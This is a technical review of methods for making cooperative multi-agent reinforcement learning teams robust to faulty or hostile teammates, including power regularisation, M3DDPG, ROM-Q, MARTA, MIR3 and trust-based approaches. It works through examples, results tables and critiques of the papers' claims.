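| Action | Normal reward | Reward if the partner attacks | Partner's power | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Giving up the first half-point of reward reduces power from 5 to 2.5, while giving up the last half-point reduces it by only 0.5. A designer can therefore remove much of the risk without making the agents fully independent.

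### Caution after a partner fails

A penalty on power can backfire if designers apply the objective only from the starting state. In the assembly-line example with λ = 0.5, the line scores 9 − 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 per round and separate work scores 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5, so the agents begin by working separately.

Suppose one agent fails for a round. When the score is calculated from the start, the penalty covers only the states the team reaches while everyone follows their policies. The state after a failure affects the score only through U_i(s′(a_j)), a task reward with no penalty, in the second bracket of the definition of power. Increasing this reward lowers the measured power at the start, so the best plan after a failure is to maximise output. The agents therefore form the assembly line, which makes nine products instead of six.

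The calculation in effect assumes that each partner will make at most one bad move and behave perfectly afterwards. After a breakdown, the team would therefore trust the faulty partner more than before.

Li and Dennis avoid this by requiring each policy to be optimal for the full objective in every state, including states the team can reach only through a failure. After the breakdown, the agents again compare 4.5 with 5 and continue to work separately. They stay as cautious as before but no more so, because the same λ applies to a partner that has failed ten times and to one that has never failed.

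### Training agents to limit power

Li and Dennis propose two training methods. One of them, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), trains an agent against simulated adversaries. At each step, with probability λ, the training program replaces the partner's action with one chosen to harm the agent.

Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) leaves the partner's behaviour unchanged. At each step, the training program also simulates the partner's most harmful action, estimates how much the agent would lose, and subtracts λ times that loss from the agent's reward. The agent therefore learns about the risk at every step, whereas an agent trained with SBPR learns about it only when a hostile move occurs. But PRIM requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action.

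Both methods found the best actions in the larger Attack-Defense game and in a four-agent game about dividing coins. The main tests used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup. One cook could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each soup needed three of the same ingredient and earned 20 points. The cooks shared a nearby pot, and each had a private pot further away.

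In a game of 105 steps, the cooks could make nine soups if one used the middle pot and the other used its private pot. But the second cook could then ruin its partner's soup by adding a wrong ingredient, which nobody could remove. If both used their private pots, they could make eight soups without this risk. The table shows averages over five training runs with λ = 0.25.

| Training method | Task reward | Power over the first cook | Power over the second cook | Regularised scores of the two cooks |
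|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 | 50.6 and 53.9 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 | 64.6 and 76.4 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 | 72.9 and 75.2 |

With PRIM, the cooks earned 10% less task reward, and the power over each of them fell by about 60%. SBPR reduced task reward by a similar amount but left more power over the first cook than PRIM did.

The difference was much greater when mistakes were rare but disastrous. In a second version of the game, the ingredients were chemicals, and mixing the wrong ones caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001. Cooks trained on the task alone earned 104.7 points but were exposed to average powers of about 140,000 and 242,000. Cooks trained with PRIM earned 94.2 points, and the average powers were only 138 and 132.

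SBPR gave little protection in this version. The cooks earned 105.0 points, but the average powers over them were still about 297,000 and 78,000. A hostile move has a probability of 0.0001 per step, so only about 1% of training games contain one and the agents rarely experience the danger. When they do, the penalty is so large that it makes learning unstable.

These results show that training can reduce power as Li and Dennis define it. They do not show how the cooks would perform with a partner that stayed broken, because the researchers evaluated the cooks with the same measure they had trained them to reduce. The agents could also see the full state of the game, unlike the soldiers in StarCraft or the pistons in Pistonball. The largest test had only four agents, and in a bigger team the average power could be low even if one member had a dangerous amount. If one of ten teammates has a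 power of 10 and the others have none, the average is 1.

A measure based on one agent changing one action also misses failures that happen together or last a long time. If two robots can each do the other's job, neither has much power, but the team stops if both fail. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, one step away from the battle would have harmed the soldier's team very little, since the soldier could have returned at the next step. The team lost because the soldier stayed away for almost the whole game.

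## Is it better to practise against bad teammates or to depend less on everyone?

Designers can prepare a team for a bad member without knowing which member it will be. They can simulate failures during training, so that agents learn what to do when a teammate misbehaves. Or they can train only with reliable teammates but penalize every agent for reacting to what it has seen, so that it depends less on all of them. Simulating failures works better when designers can list the likely ones. The general penalty takes fewer resources and did better in tests against attackers trained to beat each team, but the researchers who proposed it ran those tests.

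### Treating every teammate as hostile

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, changed MADDPG so that each agent trains as if all the others were working against it. In their method, M3DDPG, agent i learns the policy that maximises

min over a_−i of Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i),

where a_−i is the list of everyone else's actions and Q_i is the critic's estimate of agent i's total reward. The critic makes the same assumption about every later step. This is far more cautious than power regularisation, which allows for one bad move by one agent.

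Searching for the worst combination of actions at every update would take too long. M3DDPG instead shifts each of the other agents' actions a short distance in the direction that lowers Q_i fastest:

a_j* = a_j − α · g_j / ‖g_j‖, with g_j = ∇Q_i with respect to a_j.

The number α sets the length of the shift, and α = 0 gives ordinary MADDPG. Suppose a piston can expect 10 points if its neighbour rises by 3 pixels and only 2 points if the neighbour sinks by 4. If the neighbour rises by slightly less than 3 pixels, the piston loses about 1 point per missing pixel. With α = 0.1, the piston trains against a neighbour that rises by 2.9 pixels, so its "worst case" is worth 9.9 points. A larger α would cover worse behaviour, but Li and colleagues warn that it can stop the agents from learning good policies.

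Sun, Kim and How (2021) argue in *ROMAX* that M3DDPG's single step gives only an upper limit on the true worst case, because a much more harmful action may lie elsewhere. ROMAX replaces the step with a convex relaxation, an easier version of the problem that gives a guaranteed bound. ERNIE, another method in this family, instead limits how sharply an agent's estimated value can change when the others' actions change a little.

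The original tests of M3DDPG provide little evidence about bad teammates. Li, Wu and colleagues used four games in which a team faces a single opponent, such as predators chasing prey. They froze the trained team, then trained a new opponent solely to lower the team's reward. M3DDPG teams kept more of their reward than MADDPG teams in all four games, but every team member still did its job. They did find that small shifts to teammates' actions improved the learned policies, although in theory only the opponent's actions needed them.

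In a cooperative team, expecting hostility from everyone can make agents give up on teamwork. Suppose each of five robots can either help carry a crate, which earns them 10 points each if at least four lift, or do a small job alone for 2 points. If only one robot is likely to fail, the others should still lift. But a robot that expects all four teammates to sabotage the lift will choose the small job. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that M3DDPG was too pessimistic in games that were partly or fully cooperative.

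### Preparing for each possible culprit

Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, assumed that an attacker would control a fixed number of agents, K, and would choose the ones whose misbehaviour hurt most. Their method, ROM-Q, considers every possible group of K agents in turn. For each group it works out the best policy for the remaining agents if the group does its worst, and it then uses the lowest of the resulting values:

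V(s) = min over C of [ max over π_−C of min over a_C of E[ Q(s, a_C, a_−C) ] ].

C is the group of agents under attack, a_C is that group's actions, and π_−C is the policy of the other agents. The attacks exist only in this calculation, so no agent misbehaves during training.

Nisioti and colleagues tested ROM-Q on a network of two computers. Each could hold three tasks, and at each step it could process a task or pass one to the other computer, for a small penalty. An overflow carried a penalty of 100 points. Ordinary Q-learning kept both computers close to full, because idling carried little penalty and nothing went wrong in training. When an attacker controlled one of them, they often overflowed. They overflowed less often with Minimax-Q, an older method designed for a known opponent, and stayed in the safe range most of the time with ROM-Q. Without attacks, both cautious methods scored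 slightly lower than Q-learning, because they incurred more penalties by processing tasks early.

With two computers and one attacker, there were only two groups to consider. The number of groups grows quickly with team size, especially if any number of agents might fail.

| Agents in the team | Exactly one fails | Exactly two fail | Any number fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
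| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

The last column is 2^N − 1 for N agents, so each additional agent roughly doubles it. ROM-Q solves a separate optimisation problem for every group at every learning step. Methods that practise against simulated attackers have a related problem, because the team gets less practice with each case as the number of cases grows. Designers can keep the number manageable by limiting how many agents may fail. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* does this by letting the attacker corrupt any group of up to k agents, and proves that a team policy in equilibrium against such an attacker always exists.

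### Choosing when to break an agent

Many failures do little harm, and practising against them wastes training time. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, therefore train a separate program, the Switcher, to choose the most damaging moments. Their method is called MARTA. At each step the Switcher either leaves the team alone or picks one agent to fail. A second program, the Adversary, then decides what the failing agent does, either at random or so as to harm the team as much as possible. The Switcher learns to maximise

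−E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + c · f_t ) ],

where r_t is the team's reward, f_t is 1 if an agent is failing at that step and 0 otherwise, and c is the price of causing a failure. Suppose a driverless car that stops responding costs its team 1 point on an empty road and 20 points at a junction. With c = 5, the Switcher gains by disabling cars only at the junction. At c = 0 it could disable a car at every step for free, and training would produce the same excessive caution as an adversary that never rests. In a simulated traffic game, the Switcher did concentrate its failures at junctions and at the points where cars enter and leave.

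The right penalty for each failure is not always obvious, so Mguni and colleagues also describe a version with a fixed limit on the number of failures over the whole of training. In both versions, the Switcher has N + 1 options at each step, one for each agent and one for doing nothing, so the number of options does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. But the Switcher never makes two agents fail at the same time.

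The table shows average final returns in tests with faulty agents for two related standard learners, QMIX and VDN, with and without MARTA. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs. QMIX and VDN faced different fault settings, so the useful comparison is between each learner and its MARTA version.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
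| Traffic junction | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Foraging | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 |
| Chasing an evader | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 347 ± 19 | 420 ± 6 |
| StarCraft, three soldiers | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |
| StarCraft, five mixed units | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 6.05 ± 0.35 | 7.31 ± 0.57 |

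MARTA did better in every pair. The largest percentage gain, 116.7% for VDN with three soldiers, is one of the least certain, because the spread of results across the runs without MARTA was larger than their average. In the chasing game, a Switcher that had learned when to cause failures produced a better team than one that caused them at random moments, which is good evidence that timing matters. A version of MARTA built on MADDPG also beat M3DDPG in that game.

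Most of these faults were brief. At each step of a test, an agent malfunctioned with a probability between 0.1 and 0.6, and it could be back to normal at the next. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a member that breaks down and never recovers. Mguni and colleagues also prove that a simple form of their training converges, but the proof does not cover the deep neural networks in their experiments.

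### Charging agents for reacting

Mutual Information Regularization as Robust Regularization (MIR3), the method that Li and colleagues proposed in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, involves no simulated failures at all. It subtracts a penalty from the team's reward at every step:

r_t − λ · I(h_t; a_t).

I(h_t; a_t) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, so agents lose reward when what they have seen affects what they do. The weight λ sets how much reward they lose per unit of information. The algorithm uses recorded games to estimate the mutual information separately for each agent, then adds up the results. Because the penalty only changes the reward, designers can add it to any cooperative learning algorithm.

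Li and colleagues explain the effect as an information bottleneck, an idea from machine learning in which a system keeps only the part of its input that it needs for its task. Here the history is the input, the action is the compressed version, and the reward determines what is worth keeping. Suppose a piston gains 0.0003 points per step by copying a neighbour's small movements, which adds one bit of mutual information. At λ = 0.0005 the penalty for that bit is larger than the gain, so the piston stops copying. If the neighbour later breaks down, the piston won't be misled by copying it.

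The penalty also has a second reading, since

I(h; a) = E[ D_KL( π(a | h) ‖ p(a) ) ],

where p(a) is how often the agent takes each action overall. A low value keeps the agent close to its usual behaviour, whatever has just happened. In StarCraft, moving towards the enemy and attacking are useful in most situations, so a soldier that falls back on them may still do well when a teammate behaves strangely.

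The penalty applies to all of an agent's history, including its own reliable observations. The earlier example of the ball on the left or right shows the consequences. Suppose that during training the agent's own sensor is right 90% of the time and its teammate is right 95% of the time. The best policy is to copy the teammate. After training, the agent's policy is frozen and the teammate starts answering by coin toss. The table gives the agent's calculated accuracy under the best policy for each penalty, with mutual information in bits.

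| Penalty λ | Accuracy with the healthy teammate | Accuracy after the teammate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 1.6 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

A moderate penalty helps because it makes the agent less decisive mainly when the teammate and the sensor disagree, which is when copying causes harm. A heavy penalty makes the agent's answers close to random in every case. The agent doesn't switch to following its sensor alone at any value of λ, although doing so would give an accuracy of 0.90 both before and after the failure, because that policy uses as much information as copying (one bit) and earns less reward during training.

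MIR3 therefore removes dependence between agents that adds little reward and tends to leave dependence that adds a lot. It can also miss dependence altogether. For example, robots on an assembly line depend on one another, but they incur no penalty if they repeat the same movements all day.

### What the proof establishes

Li and colleagues present MIR3 as provably robust. They start from a goal that combines the team's performance in two situations:

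J(π) = J⁰(π) + E_φ[ min over π_α of J^φ(π) ].

J⁰ is performance when every agent works properly. Each φ is one possible division of the team into healthy and hostile agents, J^φ is performance under that division, and π_α is the hostile agents' policy. The claim is that J(π) is at least the sum of r_t − λ I(h_t; a_t) over a game with no hostile agents. If so, training on such games would also raise a lower bound on performance under attack.

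The proof first treats learning as an inference problem, in which the probability that an agent takes an action grows exponentially with the action's value. A hostile agent has the opposite preferences, so its probabilities are inversely proportional to a healthy agent's. If a healthy piston rises with probability 0.7, stays still with 0.2 and sinks with 0.1, its hostile counterpart rises with probability 0.09, stays still with 0.30 and sinks with 0.61. The researchers can therefore write the hostile agents' behaviour in terms of the policy they are training.

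The next step needs a strong assumption: averaged over all the ways in which agents might turn hostile, every history is equally likely. A history in which the whole team stands in a corner would count as much as one in which it fights normally. With this assumption, the terms for attacked games reduce to the overall entropy of the agents' actions. Subtracting it from the entropy of their actions given their histories leaves

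H(a | h) − H(a) = −I(h; a),

which is the penalty. Li and colleagues defend the assumption as a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about the attack. They acknowledge that it may not hold in every environment and that the bound can be loose.

The case for MIR3 rests mainly on its experiments rather than its derivation, which replaces the expected reward under attack with an unspecified constant. This is possible if rewards cannot fall below some minimum, but the resulting bound contains no information about how a particular policy changes the team's reward when a member turns hostile, which is what a designer would want to know. The derivation also gives the penalty a weight of 1, while the experiments use weights of 0.0005 or less. Li and colleagues point out that rescaling the reward can account for the difference, though at 0.0005 this means multiplying every reward by 2,000.

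### Soldiers and robots

Li and colleagues compared MIR3 with M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q on six StarCraft tasks. They trained each team five times, froze its policies, then took over one soldier and trained it to harm that particular team as much as possible. They repeated the attack with each soldier in turn. The tasks were originally impossible to win with one hostile member, so the researchers gave every team extra soldiers. In one task, four soldiers faced three.

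MIR3 performed best with a hostile teammate in all six tasks, whether the underlying learner was MADDPG or QMIX. It also did best when two soldiers were hostile, and it did not reduce performance when none were. Replays suggest that it did better because its soldiers ignored the hostile one and still concentrated their fire, although they sometimes failed to coordinate in the larger battle of nine against eight. The hostile soldier could lead ordinary MADDPG soldiers forward without firing until the enemy killed them. Teams with other defences mostly ignored it but no longer concentrated their fire.

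The other defences worked well against the attackers used in training but badly against the specially trained ones, evidently because the training attackers were too weak. This is a general risk of practice, since a team learns to beat only the attackers it trains against.

The comparison may still have been somewhat unfair to the alternatives. All the methods used the same network and general settings, but the researchers adjusted MIR3's penalty to the task and the learner. Settings can greatly affect results, as the large 2025 study of robot hands and drones found for ERNIE. M3DDPG was designed for continuous actions, so it had to be adapted to StarCraft's fixed list of moves. Li and colleagues gave it the largest shift that still let the team learn, which was only 0.003. ROM-Q had proved effective only on the two-computer network.

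The second test was a gathering task for ten robots, first in simulation and then on real robots in an arena two metres square. In simulation, MADDPG robots had learned to form a tight group and wait for the rest, so they waited indefinitely for a hostile robot that never came. MIR3 robots chased it, although their training had not involved chasing. The real robots ran the policies from simulation unchanged, and MADDPG failed completely. With M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q, the hostile robot still misled at least one of the others. MIR3 robots all gathered, this time without chasing, and their average reward was 14.29% higher than the best alternative's.

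MIR3 was also quick to train. The table gives the average time for one round of training, in seconds.

| Method | StarCraft with MADDPG | StarCraft with QMIX | Gathering robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | – | 2.16 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | – | 2.82 |

Training with MIR3 took 10.7%, 17.4% and 3.3% longer than training with no defence. ERNIE, the fastest of the other defences, took about 43%, 42% and 157% longer. The difference was greatest with the ten robots, where ROMAX took more than four times as long as training with no defence.

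### How large can the penalty be?

Li and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 0.1 in the battle of four soldiers against three, with MADDPG.

| Penalty λ | With a healthy team | With one hostile soldier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary MADDPG) | Baseline | Baseline |
| Up to 0.0005 | Slightly better | More robust |
| Above 0.0005 | Collapses | Collapses |

Their explanation is that a small penalty removes reactions the team does not need, while a large one stops the soldiers from using their histories at all. A soldier that ignores the enemy's position cannot fight, whoever its teammates are. The ball example has the same pattern, though the decline is gradual and the λ values are not comparable because the rewards are on a different scale.

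The best penalty setting was also the last safe one before performance collapsed. The researchers used 0.0005 for StarCraft with MADDPG, 0.0001 with QMIX and 0.00005 for the gathering robots, so a designer who copied the value from one task to another could easily set it too high. The collapse is visible without an attacker, so in this test a designer could have raised the penalty until the healthy team's performance began to fall and then lowered it. The sweep covers only one battle and one learner, and the warning may be less clear in other tasks.

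### Why do some methods raise mutual information and others lower it?

Kim and colleagues improved teams by rewarding mutual information, while MIR3 improves them by penalising it. These results seem to conflict partly because "mutual information" refers to a different quantity in each method. Kim and colleagues reward the dependence between two agents' actions given the state of the game, whereas MIR3 penalises the dependence between an agent's action and its own history. The table gives both measures, in bits, for pairs of pistons. Each piston rises and sinks equally often, except in the pair that always rises.

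| Behaviour | Between the two actions, given the state | Between a piston's history and its action |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise when the ball is on the right and sink when it is on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Each follows a common coin toss 90% of the time, and the toss is not part of the history | 0.32 | 0 |
| One copies its neighbour's guess, which is a coin toss | 1 | 1, for the piston that copies |
| Both always rise | 0 | 0 |

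In the first row, the pistons are responding sensibly to the ball. MIR3 penalises this response, and Kim and colleagues' bonus ignores it. In the second row, only the bonus applies. The two methods conflict only in the third row, where one agent's behaviour depends on another's through something it has observed. They conflict there because an agent can usually react to a teammate only through its own history. By the data processing theorem, its action then cannot share more information with the teammate's earlier behaviour than with that history, so penalising the information it shares with the history also limits how much it shares with the teammate's behaviour.

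Li and colleagues considered penalising the mutual information between agents' actions, the exact opposite of Kim and colleagues' bonus. They used the history instead because a failed agent also affects its teammates through their surroundings. A broken robot in a doorway changes what the others see and where they can go, even if none of them is watching what it does.

The methods also address different problems. Kim and colleagues wanted to help healthy agents discover joint behaviour they would rarely find by chance, so a bonus for moving together is useful while the team is still learning. MIR3 prepares a healthy team for a member that turns bad after training, when the others can no longer learn. In Konan and colleagues' experiment, the bad piston was there from the start, and Adv. InfoPG could learn from the bad outcomes it caused. A team that trains only with healthy members has no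 such outcomes to learn from, so the training objective has to discourage dependence on teammates.

### When practice has the advantage

Li and colleagues concede that MIR3 may do worse than training against explicit attackers when a task has only one threat or very few. The ball example supports this. A designer who knows that the teammate might start answering by coin toss can include that failure in training. If the teammate fails in more than one in nine training games, its average accuracy drops below 90% and the agent does better by following its own sensor. The agent then gets 0.90 with or without a working teammate, while no penalty achieved more than 0.58 after the failure.

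But practising against bad teammates depends on guessing the failure correctly. The agent gives up the extra accuracy it would get from a healthy teammate, and gains nothing in return if the teammate never fails or something else goes wrong. MARTA reduces the guesswork by learning which failures matter. Mguni and colleagues found that when faults moved unpredictably between agents during testing, MARTA coped better than a method based on identifying the bad agent. They did not compare it with MIR3.

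An attacker's aims can be as hard to guess as its identity. M3DDPG, ROM-Q and the harshest version of MARTA prepare agents for an enemy that wants to minimise the team's reward, but a real attacker might want something else, such as bringing one robot to a particular place. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, allow for a continuous range of aims. To keep the problem manageable, they group hostile policies by how they perform against a reference team, so that the agents can prepare for a limited number of groups.

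## How can an agent work out which teammate to discount, and what does distrust cost?

Training an agent with bad teammates, or penalizing it for reacting to teammates, also makes it warier of the good ones. An agent that could tell its teammates apart could ignore the faulty one and keep working closely with the rest. Researchers have tried letting agents learn whom to listen to, giving them explicit beliefs about their teammates, and reducing what they learn from an unpredictable partner.

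### Learning whom to listen to

*Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have to agree on a fact. The agents sit on a square grid and exchange messages only with their immediate neighbours. Each holds a value of 0 or 1, and 1 is correct. A reliable agent starts with the correct value with probability p. At every step it picks a value at random from its own and those its neighbours have just sent. A faulty agent ignores the messages it receives and always sends 0.

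In Reinforcement Learning-based Trusted Consensus (RLTC), each reliable agent keeps a trust score of 1 or 0 for every neighbour. The agent picks only from its own value and those of the neighbours it trusts. All scores start at 1 in each game, and at each step the agent can switch one score or leave them all unchanged. The table shows how these scores affect an agent with three reliable neighbours and one faulty one when every reliable agent currently holds the correct value.

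| Neighbours the agent trusts | Chance of adopting the wrong value at each step |
|---|---|
| All four | 20% |
| The three healthy ones | 0% |
| The faulty one and two healthy ones | 25% |
| None | 0%, but it could never correct a wrong starting value |

An agent that trusts all four neighbours has about a 0.1% chance of avoiding the wrong value throughout a 30-step game, and its neighbours may then copy its error. Distrusting a reliable neighbour makes this worse, because the faulty one then accounts for a larger share of the information the agent uses.

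The agents learn which scores to switch through Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each choice by trial and error. An agent receives +1 at a step if it and all its neighbours hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise. Simpler systems use fixed rules to drop the neighbours with the most extreme values, whereas these agents learn whom to drop.

Fung and colleagues tested grids of 9 and 16 agents, in which 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the agents were reliable and up to 30% of the starting values were wrong. They placed the faulty agents at random, trained the others for 20,000 games and repeated the procedure 30 times. A larger share of reliable agents ended up with the correct value under RLTC than when all agents trusted each other. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant but shows success rates only as bar charts. The gain also appeared when faulty agents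 sent 0 or 1 at random, and performance held up on grids of up to 100 agents.

However, the agents did not become good judges of their neighbours. They trusted fewer neighbours than did agents that knew in advance which ones were reliable, and they often relied on their own values instead. Two healthy neighbours frequently failed to trust each other because each agent adjusted its scores separately.

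The success rate doesn't measure what agents lose through this distrust. Agents only copy values, so every value an agent holds originated as a reliable agent's starting value or came from a faulty agent. If faulty agents always send 0, no agent can be right more often than p on average, and an agent that trusts nobody already reaches that limit. If 30% of the starting values are wrong, agents that trust nobody and agents with perfect knowledge of their neighbours would both average 70%.

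Healthy agents that ignore one another agree less often. Five such agents, each right 70% of the time, would all be right in only 17% of cases (0.7⁵). If they listened to one another until they all held the same value, they would all be right in 70%. A comparison with agents that trust nobody would have shown how much of RLTC's gain came from good judgement and how much from general distrust.

Under the reward as Fung and colleagues define it, an agent with a neighbour that always holds 0 can never earn +1. The agents with the most need to learn whom to distrust would therefore get −1 whatever they did. If the program in fact left faulty neighbours out when it calculated the reward, the reward relied on knowledge that the agents did not have.

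Even with a better reward, an agent trained with RLTC would not learn to recognise a faulty neighbour, because it looks at its current scores, not the messages it has received, when choosing which scores to switch. Over thousands of games with the same neighbours, it can learn that the left one is faulty. If the fault moved to the right neighbour after training, the agent would still distrust the left one.

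### Updating a belief from behaviour

Li and colleagues designed their Bayesian-game method for teams in which the compromised agent changes from game to game. At the start of each game, every agent receives a random type, either 0 (cooperative) or 1 (compromised). The agents do not know one another's types, so each keeps a belief, or set of probabilities, about the others' types and updates it during the game.

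Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular teammate is compromised. A healthy teammate fires at the agreed target 80% of the time and a compromised one only 20%. If the teammate holds its fire, Bayes' rule gives

P(compromised | held fire) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

The probability is 0.64 after a second failure to fire and 0.88 after a third. If the teammate then fires as agreed, the probability falls back to 0.64.

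The belief changes what the soldier should do. Suppose advancing with the teammate gains 5 points if the teammate is healthy and loses 5 if it is compromised, while staying back gains nothing. If the soldier believes there is a 10% chance that the teammate is compromised, advancing gains 4 points on average. At 64%, advancing loses 1.4 points on average, so the soldier should stay back.

If θ is the list of everyone's types and V_θ is the team's expected total reward for those types, a policy based on the belief maximises

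E over p(θ | h) of [ min over the attacker's policies of V_θ ],

where h is the agent's history. Li and colleagues contrast this with methods that use the starting probabilities p(θ) throughout and so look for one compromise between trusting a healthy teammate and resisting a compromised one. M3DDPG is an extreme case, since it treats every teammate as compromised with certainty.

Exact updating requires information about how healthy and compromised teammates behave, which is unavailable to an agent once it is in use. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the probabilities from the agent's history. During training, the program has a record of who is compromised and can use it to correct the network. The attacker trains at the same time and learns faster than the team, so the team always practises against a strong opponent.

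They tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. They then froze each trained team and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. In all three games, the teams with beliefs earned close to the maximum reward possible under attack and did about as well as teams told who was compromised. When nobody was compromised, the teams with beliefs did as well as ordinary teams.

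When the same method was run without beliefs, a compromised soldier in one StarCraft battle moved forward, and two half-healthy teammates retreated as if it were coming to help them. The enemy immediately killed a badly wounded soldier they had left exposed. Soldiers with beliefs learned to shield the wounded and concentrate their fire despite the compromised member.

Li and colleagues then added random teammates, disturbed observations and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all of these, the method beat the alternatives by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

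Their theory is more limited. They prove that a policy based on beliefs does at least as well as one based on the starting probabilities as time goes to infinity, when the belief has settled on the truth. A real team may lose the game before its beliefs settle. They also assume a single attacker whose type stays the same throughout a game, though they expect the approach to extend to several attackers and to intermittent attacks.

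### Learning less from an unpredictable partner

Sometimes the partner is still learning rather than faulty. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the Stag Hunt, a standard cooperation game. Each of two hunters can hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or catch a hare alone.

| Your choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
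|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3. Cooperation therefore pays only if p is at least 0.75. In general, the threshold is

p* = (r_h − r_s) / (r_c − r_s),

where r_c is the reward for a stag caught together, r_h for a hare and r_s for hunting stag alone.

Now suppose the partner wants to cooperate but is exploring, and hunts hare 30% of the time. Hunting stag then earns the first hunter only 2.8 points a round on average, so it does better to switch to hares. The partner then does better to switch too. Both end up with 3 points a round instead of 4, although neither was faulty or hostile. Together they lose 2 points a round, which is the most that any learning method could recover from complete distrust. Ganguly and colleagues call this difference the Cooperation Window.

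Random variation can end cooperation even when cooperating is still the better choice. If the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, cooperating yields 0.2 points more on average than hunting hares, but the result of a single hunt has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The average advantage would take about 256 rounds to reach twice its standard error, and a series of failed hunts before then could lead the hunter to switch to hares.

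The remedy that Ganguly and colleagues propose is to learn less from cooperation when the partner is hard to predict. The agent keeps a running estimate of the partner's cooperation rate, p, and moves it slightly up or down after each round. It then multiplies the advantage of its own cooperative moves by a trust factor,

1 / (1 + b v), with v = p(1 − p).

Here v is the variance of a single choice by the partner, and b sets how strong the damping is (it is not the bonus weight from earlier examples). The agent learns from hare hunts without damping because their reward does not depend on the partner. The table uses b = 4.

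| Partner's cooperation rate | Variance v | Trust factor | Average reward for hunting stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.74 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The name is misleading because the factor measures unpredictability rather than harm. A partner that never cooperates gets the same factor as one that always does. This makes sense for a learning rate, since an agent whose partner never cooperates should learn that quickly. But an agent cannot use the factor alone to work out which teammate to avoid.

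Ganguly and colleagues claim that damping lowers the threshold for cooperation, but this depends on the baseline against which the agent measures its rewards. With an ordinary two-action policy, the average update moves the agent towards stag when

τ(4p − c) − (3 − c) > 0,

where τ is the trust factor and c is the baseline. If c is the agent's true current average, and it hunts stag a share s of the time, the left side becomes

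(4p − 3)(s + τ(1 − s)).

This is positive only if p is above 0.75, whatever the trust factor. Damping then slows learning but leaves the threshold where it was.

The algorithm's baseline is an average over past rewards, however, so it can lag behind changes in the partner's behavior. Suppose b = 4. If c is still 3.6 from a time when the partner cooperated 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.61, and the factor helps preserve cooperation by making the agent more patient with a partner that has become erratic. If c is 2.5 after a bad period, the threshold rises to about 0.82, and the factor can make cooperation harder to restart.

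The published formula for the lower threshold omits the baseline and is approximately correct only if c is one point above the safe reward. Some of the published predictions also don't match the formula. For a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 and b = 1, the formula gives 0.68, but the paper lists 0.58.

Damping also slows training. Ganguly and colleagues' upper bound on the amount of training grows in proportion to e^b, which is about 55 at b = 4. Their full algorithm therefore raises b after the agent's reward falls and lowers it again once the reward improves.

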